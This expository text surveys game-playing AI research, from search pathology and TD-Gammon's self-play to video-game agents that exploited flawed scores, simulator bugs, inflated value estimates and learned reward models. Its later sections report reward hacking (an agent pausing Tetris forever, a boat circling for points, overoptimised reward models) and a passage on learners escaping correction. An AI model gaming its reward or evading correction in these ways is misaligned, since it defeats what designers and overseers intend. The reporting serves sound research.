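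Games with hidden information add another source of error. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty*, a 2022 paper on a Pokémon program, reports that the program played worse when it looked too many turns ahead. For each extra turn, it had to guess the opponent's choice, the hidden properties of the opposing team and the outcome of random events, so positions further ahead depended on more guesses.

These cases remain exceptions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes pathology as infrequent in practice, and the backgammon program in *PureTD* (2026) made fewer errors with each additional level of search.

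### Searching only where it helps

A program could ignore the parts of a search that make its scores less reliable if it had an estimate of that reliability. Wilson and colleagues proposed error-minimising minimax, which calculates an error probability for every value as it works back through the tree. At each position it keeps either the searched value or a direct evaluation, whichever is less likely to be wrong. In the example with White's two moves, it would keep the direct evaluation of the first move, which has a 10% error, instead of the searched value, which has a 19% error. This reduces the error for White's position from 17.3% to 9.1%.

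In tests on 10,000 of Pearl's games, with an artificial evaluation function that was wrong 10% of the time, this method was the only one of three that did not get worse with deeper search. Zuckerman and colleagues later found that it also beat ordinary minimax in a strongly pathological form of kalah. But the method requires the function's error rate and assumes that errors are independent, while in practice a function that misjudges a position tends to misjudge the positions that follow it. The method also cannot use the standard shortcut of skipping branches that won't affect the result, so in an ordinary game it would search less deeply in the same time.

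Nau had tried a related idea in 1983, treating scores as probabilities of winning and multiplying them. In Pearl's game, this method removed the pathology and chose the right move significantly more often than minimax did. But when the two methods played 3,200 games against each other, Nau's won only slightly more often.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero and many other modern programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. This method simulates many continuations and gives each move the average score of the continuations that follow it. It favours moves with high averages but also tries moves it has rarely visited, and an exploration constant sets the balance between the two.

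Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested whether this kind of search can also play worse when it searches more. In their artificial games, a player in a won position always has at least one winning move, and each other move loses with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. When the critical rate is 1, only one move wins.

They proved that at this rate, a large enough exploration constant makes the search pathological even if the evaluation function is perfect. Such a constant makes the program explore all moves almost equally. With two moves per turn, about two-thirds of the positions far down the tree are won for the player to move, whether the first move was right or wrong. As the tree grows, the averages for good and bad moves therefore converge, and the program has to guess between them. Although it judges every position correctly,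 averaging the values evenly amounts to assuming that both players move at random.

The proof requires an extremely large exploration constant, about 8,500 for 1,000 simulations, when scores lie between 0 and 1. But in experiments with imperfect evaluations modelled on those of the chess program Stockfish, the effect appeared with much smaller constants. At a critical rate of 1, more simulations reduced accuracy for every exploration constant tested. At 0.9, the drop was clearest with many moves per turn and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

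Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had critical rates above 0.9, as judged by Stockfish. Their games keep the same critical rate throughout, whereas chess mixes positions where almost any move works with positions where only one does, so this result does not mean that Monte Carlo search fails in half of all chess positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether the effect occurs in real games, and found few signs of it in Pearl's games.

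In their 2022 preprint, Nguyen and Ramanujan reported that minimax became pathological at critical rates as low as 0.5. In the 2024 version they put the threshold at 0.7, which fits the view that dissimilar neighbours are the main cause. But the pathology occurred even with finely graded scores, so a fine scale does not always prevent it.

### How people exploited chess programs

An opponent who understands a program's horizon can exploit it. In 1983 Friedel played a lost endgame against a commercial chess computer, the CC Sensory 9. The computer's knight was trapped in a corner next to his king. If he had taken it, the computer would have won easily with its pawns. He moved his king away instead, so that the capture came a little later in the computer's search. To postpone losing the knight, the computer gave up its pawns one after another, and the game was drawn.

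Later programs searched too deeply for this trick to work, but they still misjudged blocked positions, in which locked pawns leave the pieces little to do. In *More on computers and humans*, Mackenzie (2008) passes on a reader's account of very fast online games in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave up pieces to block the position. He then drew under the fifty-move rule, which ends a game after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

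In 2008 Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess program, in a game with three minutes per side. *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, by Copeland, describes how Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were locked, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was ahead by the usual count of piece values, but rooks are of little use in a blocked position. As the fifty-move limit approached, Rybka advanced a pawn to avoid the draw. This was a serious mistake, and Nakamura eventually broke through and gave checkmate on move 271.

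Rybka was also very short of time, so its evaluation function was not the only problem. But Copeland, who watched such games live, recalls that masters found these strategies by trial and error while the program repeated the same strategic mistakes. Rybka had similar trouble in slower games. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka Handicap Match* reports that in one game against the grandmaster Vadim Milov, Rybka made delaying moves in a closed position until it was too late for counterplay. Milov won the handicap match 4.5–3.5.

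This advantage did not last. Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that Stockfish later won a match 3–1 against Nakamura, who had Rybka's help in two games and an extra pawn in the other two.

More search would have saved the CC Sensory 9, because the loss of the knight was only a few moves beyond its horizon. It would have helped Rybka less, because little changes for dozens of moves in a blocked position, and a somewhat deeper search mostly finds more positions that the function overrates for the same reason. The Go program KataGo later lost to adversarial opponents despite searching deeply. Extra search is useful when it reaches positions that the function evaluates more accurately, or when the errors affect all moves equally and so do not change their order. It can do harm when the errors are large and independent, because comparing more positions then increases maximisation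 bias.

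## Why self-play worked in backgammon and stalled elsewhere, 1992 to 2001

After Samuel, researchers tried self-play in several other games and mostly gave it up. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) recall the common view that self-taught programs develop "eccentric and brittle strategies", which look clever but fail against strong human players and other programs. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM reported an exception, a backgammon program called TD-Gammon that started from random play and trained only against itself. Its later versions came close to the best human players. Researchers disagreed about whether it succeeded because of Tesauro's learning method or because of backgammon itself.

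### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players each roll dice to race 15 pieces around a board of 24 points and then off it, moving in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start, and two or more pieces on a point block the opponent from landing there.

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gave a neural network the number of pieces on each point and had it estimate the chance of winning. For each roll, the program scored the position after every legal move and played the best one, for both sides and without looking further ahead. After each move it changed the network's weights *w* by

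Δ*w* = α (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ.

Here *Y*ₜ is the estimate for the position at time *t*, and the sum runs over all positions *k* so far in the game. The gradient ∇*Y*ₖ is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position *k* fastest. Tesauro set the learning rate α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7. If White's estimated chance of winning rises from 60% to 70%, the rule raises the estimate for the earlier position and applies 0.7 of that correction to the position before it, 0.49 to the one before that, and so on. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces *Y*ₜ₊₁.

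TD-Gammon avoided the circularity of Samuel's method because the last target in every game was the actual result. Tesauro had warned that a network adapting to its own play could get stuck in "self-consistent but non-optimal strategies", and he expected training on whole games to produce little more than a baseline. But after up to 200,000 games, his best network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, compared with 59.4% for the best network he trained on a human expert's choices in more than 15,000 positions. The self-taught network also tied with Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

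Tesauro then added hand-designed features to the network's input and, from version 2.0, a short search. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook, lists the results. (Its training figure for the first version is higher than Tesauro's own.)

| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 300,000 | other programs | level with the best |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and others | −13 points in 51 games |
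| 2.0 | 800,000 | various grandmasters | −7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | +6 points in 20 games |

A few dozen games are a small sample in a game with dice. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a more sensitive test, the rollout, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. For opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1, TD-Gammon's rollouts favored a different move from the one experts had preferred for some 30 years. Since the program played both sides, its own mistakes could have biased the result. But a few top players tried its move in tournaments and did well, and it soon became the near-universal choice.

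TD-Gammon chose moves far better than the accuracy of its position estimates would suggest. The estimates were often wrong by about ten percentage points, while the best move and the next best often differed by one point or less. Tesauro's explanation was that the positions a player chooses between on one turn are similar, so the network's estimates for them are all off by a similar amount and still rank them correctly.

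A network's estimates could improve while its moves got worse. Tesauro first trained networks on a simple part of the ending, for which he could calculate the exact chances of winning. Their prediction error kept falling, but their choice of moves in 210 test positions usually improved for several tens of thousands of games and then got worse. He suggested that the cause might be that the test positions differed from those in training, or that the learning rule was reducing the wrong error. If two moves truly win 84.6% and 84.0% of the time, a network that estimates 84.2% and 84.3% is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 71.9% and 62.1% is much less accurate but picks the right one.

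### A much simpler learner

Pollack and Blair suspected that Tesauro's success owed much to backgammon itself. To test this, they kept self-play but replaced his learning rule with a much cruder method. Their network had 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. They added random noise to the champion's weights to create a challenger, played the two against each other, and replaced the champion if the challenger won more than half the games.

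The networks improved quickly, then declined to mediocre play. Pollack and Blair blamed luck, since a few games of backgammon can't show which of two similar players is better. They made the players swap sides and replay each game with the same dice. They also moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards those of a successful challenger, instead of replacing the champion outright, so that one lucky win would change it only slightly.

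At first a challenger had to win three games out of four. An equally good challenger would do that 31% of the time if the games were independent. Pollack and Blair raised the requirement to five wins out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000, which cut the figure to 11% and then 3.5%.

After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best players in the experiment won about 45%. The champion also improved fairly steadily against saved versions of itself from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, so it was not just cycling through strategies.

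But the result was fragile. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times, only one player was competitive. In the other nine runs, they had apparently raised the standard for challengers before enough were meeting it, which made success even rarer. In a new set of ten runs, they raised the standard only when more than 15% of challengers had succeeded over 1,000 generations. All ten players were competitive, though none quite matched the original.

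A further experiment compared self-play with training against each of three fixed opponents. The champion and the challenger each played the fixed opponent with the same dice, and the champion changed only if it lost every game and the challenger won every game. Learning against a weak opponent was fast at first and then slowed as wins became routine, while learning against a strong one started very slowly because wins were rare. The program learned better when the champion itself was the opponent than with any of the fixed opponents, because its chance of winning stayed near 50%.

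Pollack and Blair concluded that Tesauro's learning rule had helped but was not essential. Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) that their players were much weaker than his had been in 1992. When he tested his old networks against Pubeval, those with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units (the units between a network's input and output) won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of their games. Pollack and Blair had used 20 hidden units, so the fair comparison was 55.7% against their 40–45%. Tesauro estimated this gap at 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

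Tesauro also proposed a reason why the random method never matched Pubeval. Pubeval adds up fixed values for features of the board, as Shannon's chess function did. A network with hidden units can also learn that the value of one feature depends on others, so it should be able to beat Pubeval. But when Tesauro repeated the experiment, his network won only 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its weights were still so small when progress stopped that it was in effect only adding up fixed values too.

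Tesauro's figures refute the claim that the two methods reached similar levels. But they don't explain why such a crude method got as far as it did, which surprised Tesauro himself.

### The meta-game of learning

Pollack and Blair begin by explaining how self-play fails, describing learning as a second game, the "meta-game of learning," played on top of the actual game. A teacher tries to expose a student's weaknesses, and the student does best by escaping correction. In self-play, the same program or two similar ones fill both roles. Both learners can escape correction at once, so the meta-game is not purely competitive like backgammon, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

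Suppose two chess programs, A and B, train against each other, and training changes a program only when it loses. Each can attack or play for a draw. If both attack, each loses half the games. If only one attacks, it loses 15% of the games because it takes more risks, the other loses 5%, and the rest are drawn. If both play for a draw, every game is drawn. The table shows the percentage of games that leave each program unchanged, with A's figure first.

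| | B attacks | B plays for a draw |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 50, 50 | 85, 95 |
| A plays for a draw | 95, 85 | 100, 100 |

When two programs train by playing each other, training changes a program that loses and leaves alone one that draws. Habits that produce draws therefore last longer, and no intent is required. Whatever its opponent does, each program avoids correction more often by playing for a draw. Drawing every game is thus an equilibrium, because neither program can do better by changing alone. Learning then stops, however badly both would play against an unfamiliar opponent that attacks. Pollack and Blair call such outcomes mediocre stable states.

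Two learners can also settle on a narrow range of positions. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, trace this to a feedback loop. A program that is good at one kind of position, X, gains by steering games towards X. Once most games reach X, further training makes it better at X and perhaps worse at everything else. An opponent can break the loop by becoming good at X too, because the first program then no longer gains by steering there. But if the opponent also steers towards X, the two programs reinforce each other's habit.

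A third possibility is that the players take turns losing on purpose. Suppose training rewards only wins, and two evenly matched programs normally draw, so neither earns any reward. If they alternate in playing a few terrible opening moves, each wins half the time. A program that played well when it was its turn to lose would only draw, which earns no more than a loss.

Backgammon makes all three outcomes harder to reach. It has no draws, so one side loses every game. In a table like the one above, the two figures in each cell would add up to 100, and at least one of the programs would be corrected. The dice also lead to positions that neither player would have chosen, which makes it hard to keep games within a narrow range. A player who makes bad opening moves on purpose may still win, because later rolls can reverse the advantage.

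Pollack and Blair measured these reversals by taking positions from games that their final champion had played against itself and playing each one out 200 times with different dice rolls. Until the two sides' pieces had passed each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost any move could still affect the result and the program could learn from it. Dice alone do not ensure this, since in Monopoly a player who buys good properties early tends to keep pulling ahead. Pollack and Blair accepted that stronger backgammon players might see fewer reversals.

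Other features of a task may have a similar effect. Blair and Pollack point to simulated creatures that Karl Sims evolved to fight over a cube. Their speed, reach and position vary continuously, so a creature that copes with the left side of the arena can gradually extend its skill to the middle and the right.

This remained a hypothesis. Pollack and Blair could have tested it directly by running their learner on a version of backgammon with draws or without dice, but they did not. Tesauro stressed other advantages of dice. They smooth the function the network has to learn, because a small change in a position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas in chess a small change can turn a win into a loss. Dice also help bring even random games to an end, so an untrained network receives a result to learn from. Either effect could explain part of the success without any meta-game.

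### Cycles and loss of contact

Researchers ran into related failures in competitive coevolution, in which programs evolve by competing against one another, often in two populations. A program's score depends on its current opponents, so it can rise just because the opponents got worse, or stay flat while both sides improve. Samuel's Alpha had shown the second effect when it won less often as its play improved.

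In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed a way to check whether competing populations have made lasting progress. After a run, the best individual from each generation plays the best opponents from every earlier generation. If the progress has lasted, later individuals should beat all the old opponents and not just the recent ones. Pollack and Blair's matches against saved champions were a smaller version of this test. Neither test can show how a program would do against a kind of opponent that never appeared in the run.

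Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, reduced the problem to number games in which every player's true quality is known. In the simplest, each player is a number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. Two populations of 25 evolved against each other. When each player was scored against 15 opponents, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each was scored against only one, one population periodically got so far ahead that all its members won and all their opponents lost. Every player within a population then had the same score, so selection could not favor the better ones and random mutation could undo earlier progress.

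Watson and Pollack also studied cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. A small change to the rules of the number game can produce one. Suppose each player is a pair of numbers, and two players compare only the number on which they are closer, with the higher number winning. If A = (2, 9), B = (6, 8) and C = (3, 6), then A beats B by 9 to 8 and B beats C by 8 to 6, both on the second number, while C beats A by 3 to 2 on the first. So C beats A, which beats B, even though C is worse than B on both numbers. If a population moves from A to C to B and back to A, each new player beats the one before it, but the population ends where it began.

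Pollack and Blair suggested that cycles may be useful in backgammon because they help prevent a small group of mediocre champions from remaining dominant. Whether a cycle helps or harms depends on whether the learner keeps what it learned from earlier opponents, which is one reason later systems also trained against past versions of themselves and specialised opponents.

### Self-play and online play in chess

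Chess has draws and no dice, so on this account it should suit self-play badly. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) tested this in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* by adapting Tesauro's rule to their program KnightCap, which searches. KnightCap learned from the positions at the end of its best lines of search instead of those on the board. It adjusted the coefficients of an evaluation function that added up features of the position.

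KnightCap's developers gave it ordinary values for the pieces, set every other coefficient to zero, and let it play people and programs on an internet chess server. Its rating rose from 1650, a fair amateur level, to 2150, the level of a human master, in 308 games over three days. Like Samuel, they had to keep opponents' blunders from counting as the program's own success, so they ignored any rise in its evaluation score unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move.

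KnightCap then started again from the same coefficients and played only itself. After 600 games, almost twice as many as the online version had learned from, the self-play version scored 11% in 100 games against it. By the usual rating formula, that is a gap of about 360 points.

Baxter and colleagues gave two main reasons. Neither chess nor KnightCap's choice of moves involved chance, so many of its games against itself were nearly the same. Online opponents led it into positions that it misjudged and that strong players could force. Players on the server also preferred opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap met better ones as it improved. Online play therefore gave it opponents at the right level, which Pollack and Blair had found to be the main benefit of self-play, and far more variety.

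The comparison is limited because 600 games may have been too few for self-play to work in any game. TD-Gammon had needed hundreds of thousands. KnightCap's improvement also depended on its starting coefficients. When Baxter and colleagues set them all to the value of a pawn, it gained only about 300 points in more than 1,000 online games. They also mention a chess program by Beal and Smith that learned sensible piece values from about 2,000 games of self-play, with some moves chosen at random.

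Random moves or random starting positions can supply the variety that dice provide in backgammon. Tesauro recommended them for games without chance and noted that researchers had found such noise important in Othello and Go. Epstein (1994), in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, had also argued for broad experience at many levels of play, whether it came from the game or from the training setup. She found a method called lesson and practice particularly effective. It alternated short sessions against an expert with longer sessions of self-play.

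## Video-game agents that exploited scores, value estimates and reward models, 2013 to 2019

In the 2010s, video games became a standard test for learning programs. Most come with a score and computer-controlled opponents, so an agent can learn by playing one game repeatedly, without self-play. Of the best-known agents that exploited errors in this period, only the teams in a hide-and-seek game trained against copies of themselves. The others found the errors without an opponent that adapted to them.

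In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected many such cases and separated errors in the score from errors in the simulator. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy, because the score and the simulator together define the task.

### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, described a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games. The program inferred a score for each game from a short recording of a person playing, by looking for memory locations whose values rose as the game went on. It compared these values in lexicographic order, as a dictionary compares words, so that a later location mattered only if the earlier ones were equal. It then tried out button presses on an emulator, a software copy of the console, to find ones that raised the values.

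This worked well in Super Mario Bros. but badly in Tetris, where the player has to fit falling pieces into complete rows. Placing a piece earns a few points wherever it lands, so the program piled pieces up without completing rows. Just before the pile ended the game, the program paused it and never resumed, because pausing left the values it was trying to raise unchanged and losing would have lowered them.

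OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

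DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based scheme gives every situation *s* a fixed value Φ(*s*) and, ignoring discounting, rewards a move from *s* to *s*′ with Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Under this scheme, a boat that gained 10 points by moving forward would lose them when it returned, so going in circles would earn no net points. CoastRunners awarded points each time the boat hit a target and deducted none when it turned back.

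Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. A designer therefore can't judge a score without looking at the environment where the agent will earn it.

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded a team of StarCraft II agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, recover over time. Instead of destroying Protoss units, the agents collected the reward repeatedly by letting the shields recover and then damaging them again.

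In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play the arcade game Q\*bert with a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. In each generation they added random noise to a network's weights to create 798 variants, played a game with each, and averaged the best 50 to get the next network. One agent stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for another life, so it could repeat this indefinitely.

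### Flaws in the simulator

Another agent in the same experiments exploited a bug in Q\*bert itself. After completing the first level, it jumped between platforms seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the next level, the game made the platforms blink, and the score rose to nearly a million. DeepMind's human reference score for the game was about 13,500. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug, and the agent did not trigger it reliably. With slightly different starts, the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, so its average of about 263,000 is not a typical score.

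In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used self-play to train teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. This scoring matched the aim of the game and did not reward the use of objects.

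After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected no further stages, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it could move itself and the box together.

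The hiders responded by locking every box before they built a shelter. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time, and the seekers kept part of their advantage. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment allowed some of these strategies.

Self-play helped uncover the flaw, because each team's success forced the other to find something new. But it could not repair the simulator, so both teams learned to win under the physics they were given, and box riding became one more strategy to defend against. Some exploits had no defence. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, and the researchers had to enclose the arena and add a penalty for leaving it. The hiders also pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

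No general method has replaced this kind of patching. Baker and colleagues left finding one to future research. Seven years later, Dharna and colleagues still recommend repeated testing and advise researchers to distrust a new objective even after extensive tests.

### Estimates that rose as scores fell

An agent can also go wrong when the game and its score are both sound, because it acts on its own estimates of future reward. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play 49 Atari games in 2015 from the images on the screen. It used Q-learning with a neural network, without self-play, and its training target was

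*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′; θ⁻).

This is the usual Q-learning target, except that θ⁻ is an older copy of the network's weights. The program refreshed this copy only every 10,000 steps so that the targets would not shift after every update. Taking the maximum still causes maximisation bias.

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz calculated the size of this effect in 1993. As van Hasselt and colleagues report, they assumed that the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. With *m* actions, the target is then too high by up to

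γε(*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1).

The bias is largest when all actions are equally good. The *m* errors then divide the range into *m* + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the largest error is on average one gap below the top. With the 18 actions of an Atari joystick and DQN's discount factor of 0.99, the target is too high by about 0.89ε.

Bootstrapping passes the bias from a single update on to earlier actions. If each update adds a bias *b* and nothing corrects it, the total can reach *b*/(1 − γ), which is 100*b* when γ is 0.99. Errors of up to 0.1 would add 0.09 per update but could build up to an overestimate of almost 9. DQN limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so an overestimate of 9 would be large.

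Thrun and Schwartz had worked with small examples, and it was unclear whether overestimation mattered in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this by comparing DQN's average estimates with the discounted rewards that its best policy earned. They found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested, even though Atari should have been a favourable case, with no random noise in the games and a network flexible enough to fit the true values closely. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose to many times the true values, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose.

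The timing alone does not prove that the estimates caused the decline, since learning with neural networks can become unstable for other reasons. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore changed only the target and left the rest of the program as it was. Their Double DQN uses

*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, argmax *Q*(*s*′, *a*′; θ); θ⁻),

where argmax means the action with the highest estimate. As in double Q-learning, one set of weights (θ) chooses the action and another (θ⁻) evaluates it.

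The estimates came much closer to the true values, and learning became more stable. In the table, a score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human tester. In the longer test, each game began from a position a human expert had reached, so an agent could not succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

| Test on 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
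| 5 minutes, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| 5 minutes, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| 30 minutes from human positions, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| 30 minutes from human positions, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

In the five-minute test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. DQN had already played Pong almost perfectly, even though its value estimates were slightly too high. Overestimation was common but seriously hurt performance only in some games.

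Double DQN also removed only part of the bias. Its second set of weights is an old copy of the first, so the two share many errors, and they are identical right after each refresh. The retuned version refreshed the copy every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000, among other changes. Nagarajan, White and Machado's *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trained two sets of estimates, as the original double Q-learning had done. Their method reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN in 47 of 57 games.

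All these agents kept playing the actual game, so real rewards could correct an inflated estimate once the agent acted on it. An agent that trains entirely inside a learned model of a game doesn't get this correction.

### Learned simulators

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent in this way for a task based on the shooting game Doom. The agent moves left or right to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

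The training data came from 10,000 recorded games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Together these networks could simulate the game. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the simulation, without self-play or playing the real game.

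In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing in some games. It could also move in ways that made a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither trick exists in the real game. The simulator had learned only from random play, so its predictions were wrong when the controller moved in ways that random play rarely produces. The controller also received the simulator's internal state as an input, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

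In "World Models" (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the tricks less reliable by adding randomness to the simulator. The simulator assigned probabilities to several possible futures, such as a monster firing or holding its fire, and a setting called temperature controlled how often it sampled the less likely ones. At a higher temperature, a movement that had stopped a fireball in one simulated game might not stop it in the next. A controller that relied on that movement would often die, while one that had learned to dodge would do better across many variations. The added randomness also made the simulated fireballs move less realistically.

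| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with almost perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful. The lowest temperature, 0.10, had a separate problem. The simulator nearly always produced the most likely future, in which no monster fires, so the controller survived whatever it did and gained nothing by learning to dodge. The results at 1.00 and 1.15 are better evidence that randomness discourages exploitation. Between those temperatures, the score in the simulator fell while the real score rose by 224 points, about three times the uncertainty from averaging 100 games. But Ha and Schmidhuber give only one result per temperature, and controllers trained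 separately at the same temperature might differ by more than 224 points.

Choosing the temperature also required scores from the real game, because the simulator's scores were highest at 0.10, the setting in the table with the lowest real score.

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating a cycle in which the controller plays the real game, the simulator learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains again in the improved simulator. If a trick that worked in the simulator fails in the real game, the simulator can learn from the recording of that failure. Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents, which appeared from 2019, work this way. They also simulate only short stretches of play at a time, so errors have less time to build up.

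### Learned reward models

Atari games have a score, but many tasks do not, and a programmer may be unable to write one that captures what people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's judgements instead. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward.

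The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to *R*₁ for the first clip and *R*₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

exp(*R*₁)/(exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

A clip that scores 1 point more than another should be preferred 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the choices people made. The process repeats as people judge new clips of the agent's latest behaviour, their judgements update the reward model, and the updated model trains the agent.

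To test whether collecting human judgements throughout training mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version that collected them only at the start. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies. The agent was playing the game's built-in opponent, so the rallies did not result from two learning agents converging on a draw.

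A program made the judgements in these tests, always preferring the clip with the higher game score, so human error was not the cause either. A more likely cause is the narrow range of clips. An untrained Pong agent loses nearly every point, so early clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model can learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad, but it has little evidence that scoring is good. It would then rate an endless rally about as highly as any other result.

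In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested reward models trained on much better play. They trained agents on nine Atari games, starting from recordings of an expert and adding as many as 6,800 judgements during training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

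No game showed a significant improvement when new agents learned from a finished reward model, though this might seem easier than learning from one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. During training, the reward predicted by the frozen model kept rising while the game score collapsed. Researchers now call this overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the true outcome starts to fall.

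Ibarz and colleagues found that most of the frozen reward models tracked the game score well, especially when rewards were summed over 1,000 steps. The match was looser over 25 steps, and the researchers suggest that agents could exploit badly timed rewards. For example, a reward model might give the reward slightly before the agent picks up a key. If an agent always goes on to take the key, its total is still about right and its behaviour doesn't reveal the error. But another agent could collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

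### Why fresh judgements help, and when they don't

Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation when they kept updating the reward model. An agent that earns reward from an error in the model tends to repeat the behaviour, so the behaviour soon appears in the clips that judges see. The judges prefer other clips, the reward model learns to score the behaviour lower, and the agent is no longer rewarded for it. The game score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, particularly when some judgements were wrong.

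This took few judgements. The clips covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, but they came from its current behaviour, so they were concentrated where it was looking for reward. The method would work less well against an exploit the agent rarely used, since random clips might miss it.

Collecting more judgements can't correct an error that the judges keep making. When people replaced the program as judges, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips where the character died, although the game doesn't penalise death in its score, and the agent became passive. That game was also unusually sensitive to labelling mistakes, and people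 mislabelled 5–10% of the clips.

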